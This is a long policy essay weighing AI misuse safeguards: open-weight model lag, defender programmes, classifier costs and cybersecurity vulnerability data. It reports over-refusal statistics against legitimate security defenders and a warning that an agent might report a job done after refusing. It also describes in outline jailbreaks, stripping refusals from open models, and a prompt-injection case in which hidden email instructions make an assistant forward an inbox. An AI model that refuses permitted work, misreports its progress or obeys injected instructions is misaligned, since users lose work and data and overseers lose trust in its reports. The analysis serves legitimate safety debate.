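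Models a few months behind the leaders can also be much less capable if the leaders have just improved sharply. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the biggest jumps it has recorded, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. In a joint test by the two institutes, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the American leaders, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

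The value of a safeguard therefore depends a great deal on how new the dangerous ability is. Models have written convincing phishing emails for years, so refusing to write one prevents very little harm. Refusing help that only the best current models can give may prevent a lot of harm, but only until an open model can give the same help.

A consultant at the security company GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). These discussions don't show how many attacks followed, or whether the hackers had first tried a closed model and given up.

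### The adaptation buffer

If every dangerous ability eventually becomes available without safeguards, a safeguard on a closed model only delays misuse. Policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees with critics about the spread of AI but draws a different conclusion.

Toner separates two things a policy might try to control. One is the frontier, or what the best models can do at a given moment. Training a frontier model keeps getting more expensive, so only a few companies can do it and governments can keep track of them. The other is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. The cost of reproducing a fixed ability falls quickly once somebody has achieved it. Toner says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI found in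 August 2025 that the delay was a year or less.

Terrorists and criminals need only a fixed level of ability from a model, not the best model in the world. A government that wanted to keep that ability from them indefinitely would have to monitor more and more people with smaller and smaller computers, which Toner thinks would be ineffective and oppressive. But she also criticises opponents of such controls who make this argument and go no further, because the danger remains even if no one can stop the technology from spreading.

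Her alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when it becomes cheap and widely available. During that time, companies that run power grids and water systems can change how they protect their networks, and governments can stockpile protective equipment or require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability, for instance by keeping new models closed for a while. Researchers can also lengthen it by getting better at predicting that spread, so that preparation starts earlier.

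AISI has a narrower version, which it calls preparation time, in which defenders use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Defenders therefore have about as long as open models lag behind closed ones, which AISI estimated in July at 4 to 7 months. Toner's buffer can begin before anyone has built the model, if the forecast is good enough. When she wrote, she thought it had already begun for models that help novices make known viruses.

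*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) explains what defenders might do with the time. It divides harm into five stages: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Safeguards and restricted access work on the first two stages, while what the paper calls adaptation works on the last three, taking the spread of the ability as given. The paper's example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets.

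- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company could keep its employees' contact details private, and the police could make punishment more likely.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Staff could learn to recognise such emails, and the company could let very few of them see the most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards. The company could keep false documents among the real ones, so that a thief who sells the files can't be sure what he has.

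These measures work equally well whether the criminal used a guarded model, an altered one or no AI at all, so criminals can't avoid them by switching tools. Bernardi and colleagues still recommend using adaptation alongside safeguards, because neither is enough on its own.

How much the buffer is worth depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose that a new ability would do a certain amount of damage if it spread today, and that defenders can reduce this by 10% each month. A four-month delay leaves 66% of the damage and a seven-month delay leaves 48%. If they manage only 1% a month, the same delays leave 96% and 93%, and the months of restricted access have achieved very little beyond postponing the harm. (These rates are invented.)

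Toner admits the time may be too short. A new technique might suddenly make already public models much better at hacking, or the owners of critical infrastructure might be unable to change quickly enough.

### What defenders did with Mythos

The clearest test so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026. Anthropic's programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 organisations that make or run widely used software. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more would join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

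In *Project Glasswing*, a May 2026 update, Anthropic wrote that many developers would soon have equally capable models and that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to release one safely. It wanted defenders to have a head start before many developers had such models.

Anthropic says the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

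Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for all its models up to 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
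| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Nearly seven months after the programme began, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Even a fix doesn't protect anyone until people install it. But not every report requires a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, so some will be false alarms, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered some of its totals in November after discovering that many reports were duplicates.

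Defenders were evidently held back by the work that follows finding a flaw. Somebody has to confirm each one, write a report, design a repair and check that it doesn't break anything else. Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that the programme's dashboard listed 421 fixes in about early September. If that count is right, maintainers made roughly 200 more in the following two months. At that pace, they would need about four years to deal with the other reported flaws.

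Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, and he doubts some of Anthropic's numbers. The detailed ledger listed only 202 fixes, while the dashboard showed 421. Claude had rated 91.5% of a group of flaws as high or critical, but the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. He also found 18 flaws that someone had repaired before Anthropic reported them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy about the data" and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it without the details.

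Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he's right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws without it, and restricting it delayed them less than Anthropic thinks. Anthropic says that public models can find large numbers of flaws, but that Mythos finds the most sophisticated ones and is better at exploiting them. Outside tests support Anthropic's claim about exploitation, which is probably where criminals need the most help.

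Companies that own their code fixed flaws much faster than volunteers did. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. This suggests that paying people to repair open-source software would have been a better use of the buffer than providing access to an even better model for finding flaws.

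Fixing a flaw in an open-source program can reveal it to attackers, because the fix is often public before users receive the update. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes in Firefox into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. An attacker with an open model may therefore have only the time between the fix and the update to exploit the flaw, which can be much shorter than the lag between open and closed models.

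The restriction on Mythos gave defenders time, and the partners used it well. But most of the flaws Anthropic reported in open-source software were still unfixed when the lag measured by Epoch would have run out, so a critic could fairly say that much of the time was wasted. Even so, attackers would have been better off if Anthropic had released Mythos without safeguards in April, when nobody had fixed any of these flaws.

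### Should the defences be somewhere else?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise defences outside the model even more. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, they argued that whether a model's help is dangerous usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email may read exactly like a real message from a bank, and the harm depends on who sends it and where its link goes. A model could avoid writing such emails only by refusing a lot of ordinary office work.

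Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences against misuse belong near the point where the harm occurs. An email provider, for example, can see that a stranger has sent the same message to 100,000 people and block the message, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

This is a strong argument against relying on refusals for everyday harms, but a weaker one against other safeguards. A model may have access to only one conversation, but its developer can see the account's history, its payment details and sometimes the customer's identity. The argument is also weaker for subjects where few requests are innocent. Context rarely matters much, for example, when someone asks for step-by-step help with making a nerve agent.

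Downstream defences also have to be in place before they can replace safeguards on models. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, calls that overstated. He argues that attackers move faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. They may both be right, since a defence that eventually protects every hospital doesn't help much if criminals attack before it is installed.

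The Mythos figures support Papadatos's position, at least for now. They also suggest that safeguards and downstream defences are less opposed than the debate implies, because if a hospital needs a year to improve its network, it benefits from anything that keeps a new kind of attack rare during that year.

### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Kapoor, Narayanan and other researchers have also argued that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing technology. A model adds no marginal risk by explaining something available in any library or by doing what last year's open models can already do.

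In the worked example, the unguarded model let 626 people finish, 572 more than would have finished without AI, so its uplift is 572. But if 322 people could finish with a substitute that is already public, the model's marginal risk is only 304, which is also the most that a perfect refusal could prevent.

Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether one safeguard on one model is worth having. It's less reliable as a rule for a whole industry, because each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, and each model raises the total risk by 5% over the one before. Every developer can truthfully say that its release made little difference, but by the end the risk has gone up by 63%. To prevent this, a regulator would also have to limit the total risk and check each model against that limit.

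The measure also depends on an honest account of the alternatives. A developer that wants to publish a model has a reason to exaggerate the danger of existing ones.

### Can developers leave the dangerous knowledge out?

Removing a model's refusals is easy partly because the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share. Some developers have therefore tried to keep models from learning dangerous material by removing it from the training text. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI did this for its open-weight GPT-OSS models.

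The best evidence that this works comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text that might help someone make biological weapons. The models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times as many as models with protections added after training could withstand. Casper says in his talk that those later protections typically fail after a few dozen steps.

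Ten thousand steps is a real obstacle for a novice, who would also need to find the right material to train on. A well-funded group with its own experts could probably overcome it, but would need the model less. A simpler weakness is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it along with a question. A model that can search the internet may find what its developer left out.

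The results come from small models, and larger models may be better at working out the missing facts from related ones. Filtering is also much harder for cybersecurity than for biology, because programmers need almost all the knowledge of software that attackers need. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that filtering might leave a model "naive", so that it fails to recognise when someone is using it for harm.

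*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* describes the field as a cat-and-mouse game in which new attacks follow new defences. On present evidence, filtering protects an open-weight model for much longer than refusals do, but not permanently. It also protects only that model, so if another developer publishes an equally capable one without removing the dangerous material, anyone who wants that knowledge will use the unfiltered model. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* therefore recommends combining better protections with agreed limits on what developers may publish and efforts to make society more resilient.

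### "If we don't release it, someone else will"

When developers say that holding a model back is pointless because a competitor will release something similar, they are making the same kind of argument as the critic of safeguards, with rival companies in place of criminals.

Anthropic adopted a version of this argument in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. The company had previously promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the new policy no longer commits the company to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

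The condition about a lead makes this policy more reasonable than the slogan. If Anthropic were a year ahead, a pause would delay a dangerous ability by up to a year, and defenders could use that time. If a rival were only a week behind, a pause would gain a week and leave the lead to a company that might be less careful. But when several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so if they all adopted this policy, none would pause, even if each thought it would be best for all of them to pause.

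Each developer may be right that someone else will probably release a dangerous model, even though the developers could prevent it if they all held back. Suppose five developers each have an independent 50% chance of releasing one. The chance that at least one of them will is 97%. If one developer rules it out, the chance falls only to 94%, so that developer has some reason to say its restraint hardly matters. If all five rule it out, the chance falls to zero.

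Whether they can reach that outcome depends on what each stands to gain. Suppose there are two developers, and each loses 5 units to misuse if either releases the model. Releasing it brings in 3 units, which they share if both release it. The table shows each developer's result, with developer A's first.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| A releases | −2, −5 | −3.5, −3.5 |

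Developer A loses less by releasing its model if it expects developer B to release, but does better by holding back if it expects B to hold back. Both could end up releasing a model that neither wanted to release, only because each expected the other to. Credible promises from both to hold back would solve this problem.

Promises are not enough if releasing earns 6 units instead of 3. A developer that releases alone then comes out ahead by 1, so each developer does better by releasing, whatever the other does. Both release and each loses 2, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the developers need an outside rule or an enforceable agreement to get out of it. AI companies are probably closer to this second case, because they collect the revenue from a release while most of the damage from misuse falls on other people.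 In Perry World House's 2025 collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Miles Brundage warns that competition is already leading developers to cut corners.

The argument also depends on a factual claim about the competitor, which people often don't check. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner discussed American companies that wanted to sell huge numbers of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and that said China would make the same deal if they didn't. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that China couldn't make the chips, and Toner agreed.

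For AI models, the claim has a better basis, since Chinese developers publish models that are only months behind. But they don't always release them as soon as they can. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That delay was short, but a company that believed restraint was pointless wouldn't have waited.

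Anthropic didn't follow the slogan with Mythos either. It expected other companies to have similar models soon, so it gave defenders a head start instead of releasing the model at once. Even a developer certain that someone else will release an equally dangerous model has to consider when that will happen and what people could do in the meantime.

Agreements between companies would have little effect on open-weight models unless Chinese companies joined, since many of the best ones are Chinese. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese specialists, examines whether the two governments could work together against misuse by criminals and terrorists. The governments have more reason to cooperate on this than on most questions about AI, because an altered model that anyone can download is as useful for attacking a hospital in Shanghai as one in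 Chicago.

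## When should a safeguard be loosened or dropped?

A developer should keep a safeguard if the harm it prevents is greater than everything it costs. In the notation used earlier, that means

H₀ − H₁ > C,

where C also includes whatever the same money and staff would have achieved in their best alternative use.

### A break-even example

Suppose a model has 10 million sessions a month. A safeguard wrongly blocks 1% of them, and each of those 100,000 mistakes costs the user $2 in lost time, or $200,000 a month in total. If the safeguard cuts the harm from misuse by 30% and costs nothing else, it is worth keeping when

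0.3 × H₀ > $200,000,

which means that the expected harm without it has to exceed about $667,000 a month. (These numbers are invented.)

The threshold depends heavily on these assumptions. If the safeguard wrongly blocks only 0.05% of sessions, the rate Anthropic reported for its newer classifiers, the threshold falls to about $33,000. If it still wrongly blocks 1% of sessions but cuts harm by only 1.5%, as it did for the determined group in the earlier example, the threshold rises to more than $13 million.

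The same arithmetic can show that a developer should loosen a safeguard but keep it. Suppose the expected harm is $2 million a month, and a stricter setting would prevent 35% of it but wrongly block 2% of sessions.

| Setting | Harm prevented | Cost of false positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ordinary | $600,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Strict | $700,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 |

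The ordinary setting is better than the strict one, because the strict setting adds $100,000 of protection but costs users another $200,000. The strict setting is better only if the expected harm is above $4 million. A developer who compared the strict setting only with having no safeguard would keep it, because it is better than nothing.

This method is much harder to apply to rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance each month of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage is an expected harm of $1 million a month, so the safeguard in the first example would be worth keeping. If the chance were half that, the safeguard would not be worth keeping, and nobody can estimate such a small chance to within a factor of two. People who disagree about these safeguards often disagree about how likely the disaster is, even when they seem to be arguing about jailbreaks.

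### What Fable 5's users paid

Users vary widely around the $2 average. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic's early data showed that Fable 5's classifiers passed the user to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. Some of those requests were harmful, so the false positive rate was lower still. But the interruptions were concentrated in a few subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests that counted refusals as wrong answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, this lowered Fable 5's score from 93% to 56% and its rank from second to 94th.

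The fallback made the interruptions less disruptive on another test, Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to the weaker model. The overall pass rate was 22%. A somewhat worse answer is better for the user than no answer. But safeguards that divert questions also make it difficult for outsiders to measure what the model can do.

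Anthropic expected many of these interruptions. It gave its classifiers a "safety margin", so that a request has to look clearly harmless to get through, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a person who gets only slightly past the classifier gets answers to requests that it was blocking out of caution, and these contain little that is dangerous. Anthropic thought every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was of this minor kind.

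The classifier that Anthropic added that month to end the government's suspension is harder to defend if, as the company says, the technique it blocks gave access only to routine work that weaker models could also do. In that case, blocking the technique prevented almost no misuse, and even a few extra interruptions for programmers would be too many. The change may still have been worth making, because the alternative was probably a longer suspension.

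The biology classifier should also be judged against the available alternative. At first it blocked nearly every biology question, which made it a terrible product, compared with a precise classifier, for anyone who wanted to understand a blood test. But Anthropic didn't have a precise one ready, and says waiting for it would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. A crude safeguard can be the right choice for a short time if it lets people use the rest of the model.

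A safeguard stops being the right choice once a better one exists. Anthropic's narrower August classifier let through many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork than the earlier version did. In its announcement, Anthropic gave no figure for how many dangerous requests either version missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened protection.

Computing is now a comparatively minor expense, since Anthropic's newer classifiers add only about 1% to running costs. Skilled staff are scarcer. Anthropic moved people from other teams to work on Fable 5's safeguards, and the work they would otherwise have done counts toward C.

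### Do safeguards stop defenders and spare criminals?

Security staff have the best-documented complaint. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused none about reading logs, but 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening a system, which means closing off ways into it before an attacker finds them.

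Wording made a large difference. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of those that didn't. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students explained that they were authorised defenders, and 11.6% of requests with no explanation. Students may have explained themselves mostly when asking for something sensitive, but that can't be the whole reason, because the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed the explanations from the refused requests and tried the same set of tasks again.

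These figures probably overstate the problem today, because the three models date from 2024 and Campbell and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 only 6.6%, so developers had a good deal of choice about how much to hinder defenders.

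Campbell and colleagues conclude that the burden falls on defenders, because attackers can use tools that never refuse. But they didn't study attackers. A criminal who gives one of these models the same prompt should get the same refusal. If he can switch to an unguarded model, so can a defender, as Õunapuu did.

The critic can fairly reply that a hospital's security team may not be allowed to give details of its network to an altered model published by a stranger, a restriction criminals don't face. Defenders also have little time during an attack. The problem could get worse as companies hand security work to AI agents. A person can rephrase a refused request, but Campbell and colleagues warn that after a refusal, an agent might leave the system exposed while reporting that the job is done.

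The objection is partly right. Where criminals can easily switch to other tools and defenders can't, a safeguard may do more harm than good, and the developer should loosen it, at least for defenders. But a user's claim in a chat to be a defender is weak evidence, because a criminal can type the same thing. The model shouldn't treat an honest explanation as an admission of bad intent either.

### Verified access and its limits

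Developers have responded by checking identities outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, each with looser safeguards than the one before:

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to incidents, analysing malware and confirming that a vulnerability is real. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers penetration testing and writing exploits. Only organisations can apply. The target is two weeks, but by December 2026 high demand was making reviews take longer.
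- Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no target.

Two days is an improvement on an October version of the page, which promised a decision or a request for more information within seven business days. It is still a long time for someone whose network is under attack, so defenders have to apply before they need the help.

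Õunapuu may not have needed the programme. Anthropic says its ordinary models can review code and patch known problems, so if he was only trying to make a one-line fix, the safeguard probably blocked him by mistake. A better classifier would help prevent such mistakes. But he also wanted a model to prove that the flaw was real and to test whether published attacks would work against his product. Anthropic restricts confirming exploits on purpose, so only verification or a looser policy would help him with that work.

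Applicants give up privacy as well as time. They have to show a government ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that a contractor, Persona, holds the images and that Anthropic can view them when needed, for instance to review an appeal. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* adds that verification may involve storing a template of the person's face, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. A leak may be unlikely, but people can't change their faces afterwards as they would a password.

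Members generally have to let Anthropic retain their data too, although organisations that already have an exemption for its most powerful models can keep that exemption for internal work. Retention is a real sacrifice for a company with secrets in its code, but it makes monitoring possible, and monitoring caught the Chinese hacking campaign.

The programme excludes some honest people. A penetration tester who works alone can't get the tier that covers penetration testing. A small firm without public credentials needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, and separate approval to work for clients. Anthropic may also turn an organisation down because of the country it operates in, or because it mainly serves police, military or intelligence customers. Approved users may still have legitimate work blocked, and Anthropic can withdraw their access if it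 sees activity that breaks its policies.

Looser rules for verified users also make their accounts more valuable to steal. Anthropic therefore requires members to use multifactor authentication and to replace the keys that connect their software to the model at least every seven days. Verification reduces a safeguard's burden on people who qualify, but the developer still has to consider its effect on everyone else.

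### When a filter makes people careless

A safeguard can also do harm by persuading people that they don't need stronger protection. Sander Schulhoff runs HackAPrompt, a competition that has collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he criticises guardrails, the filters that security companies sell to businesses.

Schulhoff's main complaint is that vendors often test their guardrail on a fixed list of prompts that people wrote to attack other systems, then report that it stopped nearly all of them. Real attackers see what fails and change their approach. When Schulhoff and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic adapted their attacks in this way, they got through guardrails and other defences far more often than the defences' makers had reported.

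He worries most about AI agents that read untrusted text. For example, someone might let an assistant read and send email. An attacker could send a message with hidden instructions to forward the inbox, and the assistant might obey. Without a filter, the owner might have let the assistant only read email, but with one advertised as stopping 99% of attacks, they may let it send email too.

Suppose a filter really stops 60% of attacks, but its owner trusts it enough to connect the assistant to data worth five times as much. Expected damage is then 0.4 × 5, or twice what it was before. The filter would have been worth having if the owner had changed nothing else. In general, trust cancels the benefit when the possible damage grows by more than one divided by the share of attacks that get through, which is a factor of 2.5 here. (These numbers are invented too.)

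Some of Schulhoff's other arguments are weaker. He points out there are more possible prompts than atoms in the universe, so a guardrail that stops 99% of them still misses a vast number. Like the proofs that filters must fail somewhere, this doesn't show how hard those prompts are to find. He also says guardrails don't discourage attackers, because people in his live challenges kept going even when it took them longer. But people who enter a contest to break guardrails are the least likely to give up, and they don't risk arrest. The extra time they needed might have stopped someone less keen.

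Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, reaches a more moderate conclusion: businesses should keep their guardrails, because they make attacks harder, and add monitoring to catch what gets through. The advice is sensible, though it also suits Blue41's product. Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails* also recommends combining guardrails with other defences. It adds that they should be tested against attackers who are trying to do real damage, in the application where the guardrails will run.

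Schulhoff is persuasive about one kind of guardrail. If a shop adds a filter to stop its customer-service chatbot from explaining how to make weapons, a wrongdoer can ask the underlying model directly. The filter may save the shop from embarrassment, but it barely reduces harm. Schulhoff doesn't extend this argument to the companies that build the models. He says that only they can prevent their models from giving out this information, and that doing so is easier than defending an agent.

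### The climb to Armageddon

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (preprint 2024, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne make a much broader argument that safety can backfire. Their argument is a version of what Hirschman called the perversity thesis.

They ask the reader to imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for some chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. They think AI may be in the same position, for these reasons:

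1. AI will at some point fail badly. They suggest counting an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle more than as advice, and say that anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant must decide which premise to reject. They also exempt most ordinary precautions, such as locking a front door, which doesn't help burglars become more dangerous.

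The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose the damage from a first failure doubles with every year of progress, and safety measures delay that failure by two years. If failure is certain either way, the delay makes it four times as bad. But if the measures also reduce the chance of failure ever happening to below one in four, expected damage falls.

Whether failure is certain depends on how quickly the danger shrinks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper about losing control of AI, uses the formula 1 − e^(−H) for the chance of at least one catastrophe, where H is the sum of the monthly risks, or hazards. A constant hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 6 over fifty years, which makes a catastrophe almost certain. If safety research halved the hazard every year, the total would never exceed 0.24, and the chance of a catastrophe would never exceed about 21%.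 Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, so we can only guess whether failure is certain.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists think that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety requires precision while destruction doesn't. They also think that using powerful AI to improve safety wouldn't solve the problem, since even a brief period in which danger outpaced safety could be disastrous.

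Mitigators accept that a failure will happen and try to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, but they doubt that anyone could contain the worst disasters. They concede that some measures both add to the danger and protect against it. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, which gives her further to fall, but they would also let her catch herself when she slips, so providing them "could be a great idea".

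Holists object to judging everything by the first failure. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes his first successful attack much bigger, but you should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they answer that AI differs because nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, and that a powerful AI might simply ignore humanity. This answer is reasonable but hard to reconcile with an argument that starts by assuming a deadly failure is certain. They also admit that they have no decisive reply to someone who thinks a larger first failure would frighten people into stopping for good.

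Much of the published criticism concerns a companion paper by Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne, which argues that preventing small accidents could remove the warnings that might persuade governments to ban dangerous AI research. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, find the worry compelling but reject the proposal to let accidents happen and make use of them. They doubt that it's permissible to let people be seriously harmed for a ban that may never come. A small accident might look like a glitch that engineers can fix, a large one might come too late, and a dangerous AI might give no warning. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, disputes the companion paper's more basic claim that extremely powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have replied to their critics and still defend their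 doubts about alignment.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the climber is a poor match for people who mainly propose pausing AI development, because chalk helps her go up and a pause would keep her where she is. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe four ways that efforts to make AI follow human intentions could increase large-scale risks, and suggest how to reduce each one.

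The argument has some force for safeguards against misuse, because Anthropic's broad biology classifier did let it release a more powerful model, Fable 5, sooner. But removing the classifier would leave the model just as powerful and take away a protection against misuse. If the argument works here, it is a reason not to release or build such a model, rather than a reason to offer it without safeguards.

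### Six questions

Whether to keep a safeguard mostly depends on who causes the harm, how much extra effort it takes to evade the safeguard, how good the substitutes are, whether a workaround found by one person works for everyone, how long the effect lasts, and who bears the burden of the safeguard. The table applies these questions to a biological-weapons classifier on a leading closed model, such as Fable 5, and to the trained refusals of a downloadable model that is well behind the leaders.

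| | Classifier on a leading closed model | Refusals on a lagging open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm? | Novices and small groups, but also governments | Mostly people who need little skill or help |
| How much does evasion cost? | Hours for an expert, probably far more for a novice | Minutes, or nothing with a ready-made copy |
| How good are the substitutes? | Months behind | As good or better |
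| Does one break serve everyone? | Until the developer notices and fixes it | Yes, permanently |
| How long does the effect last? | Until open models catch up | Until someone publishes an altered copy |
| Who pays? | Mainly biologists | Honest users of the original version |

The classifier does well on most of these questions if Anthropic is right that Fable 5 could give a would-be attacker help that isn't available elsewhere. It will do little to stop governments. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have biological or chemical weapons programmes, and these states have their own scientists and plenty of time. Even a small effect on novices could matter a lot. If a safeguard prevented 1% of the roughly 12,000 extra deaths a year in Righetti's very uncertain estimate, it would save 120 lives a year on average, though one company's classifier can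 affect only part of the risk.

The harm from blocking biologists could also be large, because a classifier that slows the search for a new drug can lead to deaths. That is a reason to loosen the classifier for people who can prove who they are, as Anthropic has started to do with a separate verification programme for life scientists, but not to remove it for everyone. The case for removing it would become strong if an open-weight model offered the same help without a filter, or if good trials showed that the help made no difference to what novices could achieve.

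Refusals in an open-weight model are easy to remove, so, like copy protection, they mostly inconvenience honest users. The developer should loosen or drop them where they get in the way of honest work, such as repairing software. They may still be worth keeping for requests that people make on impulse, since someone who asks out of anger or curiosity may not go looking for a copy without them. But the developer should give them no weight when deciding whether a model is safe to publish.
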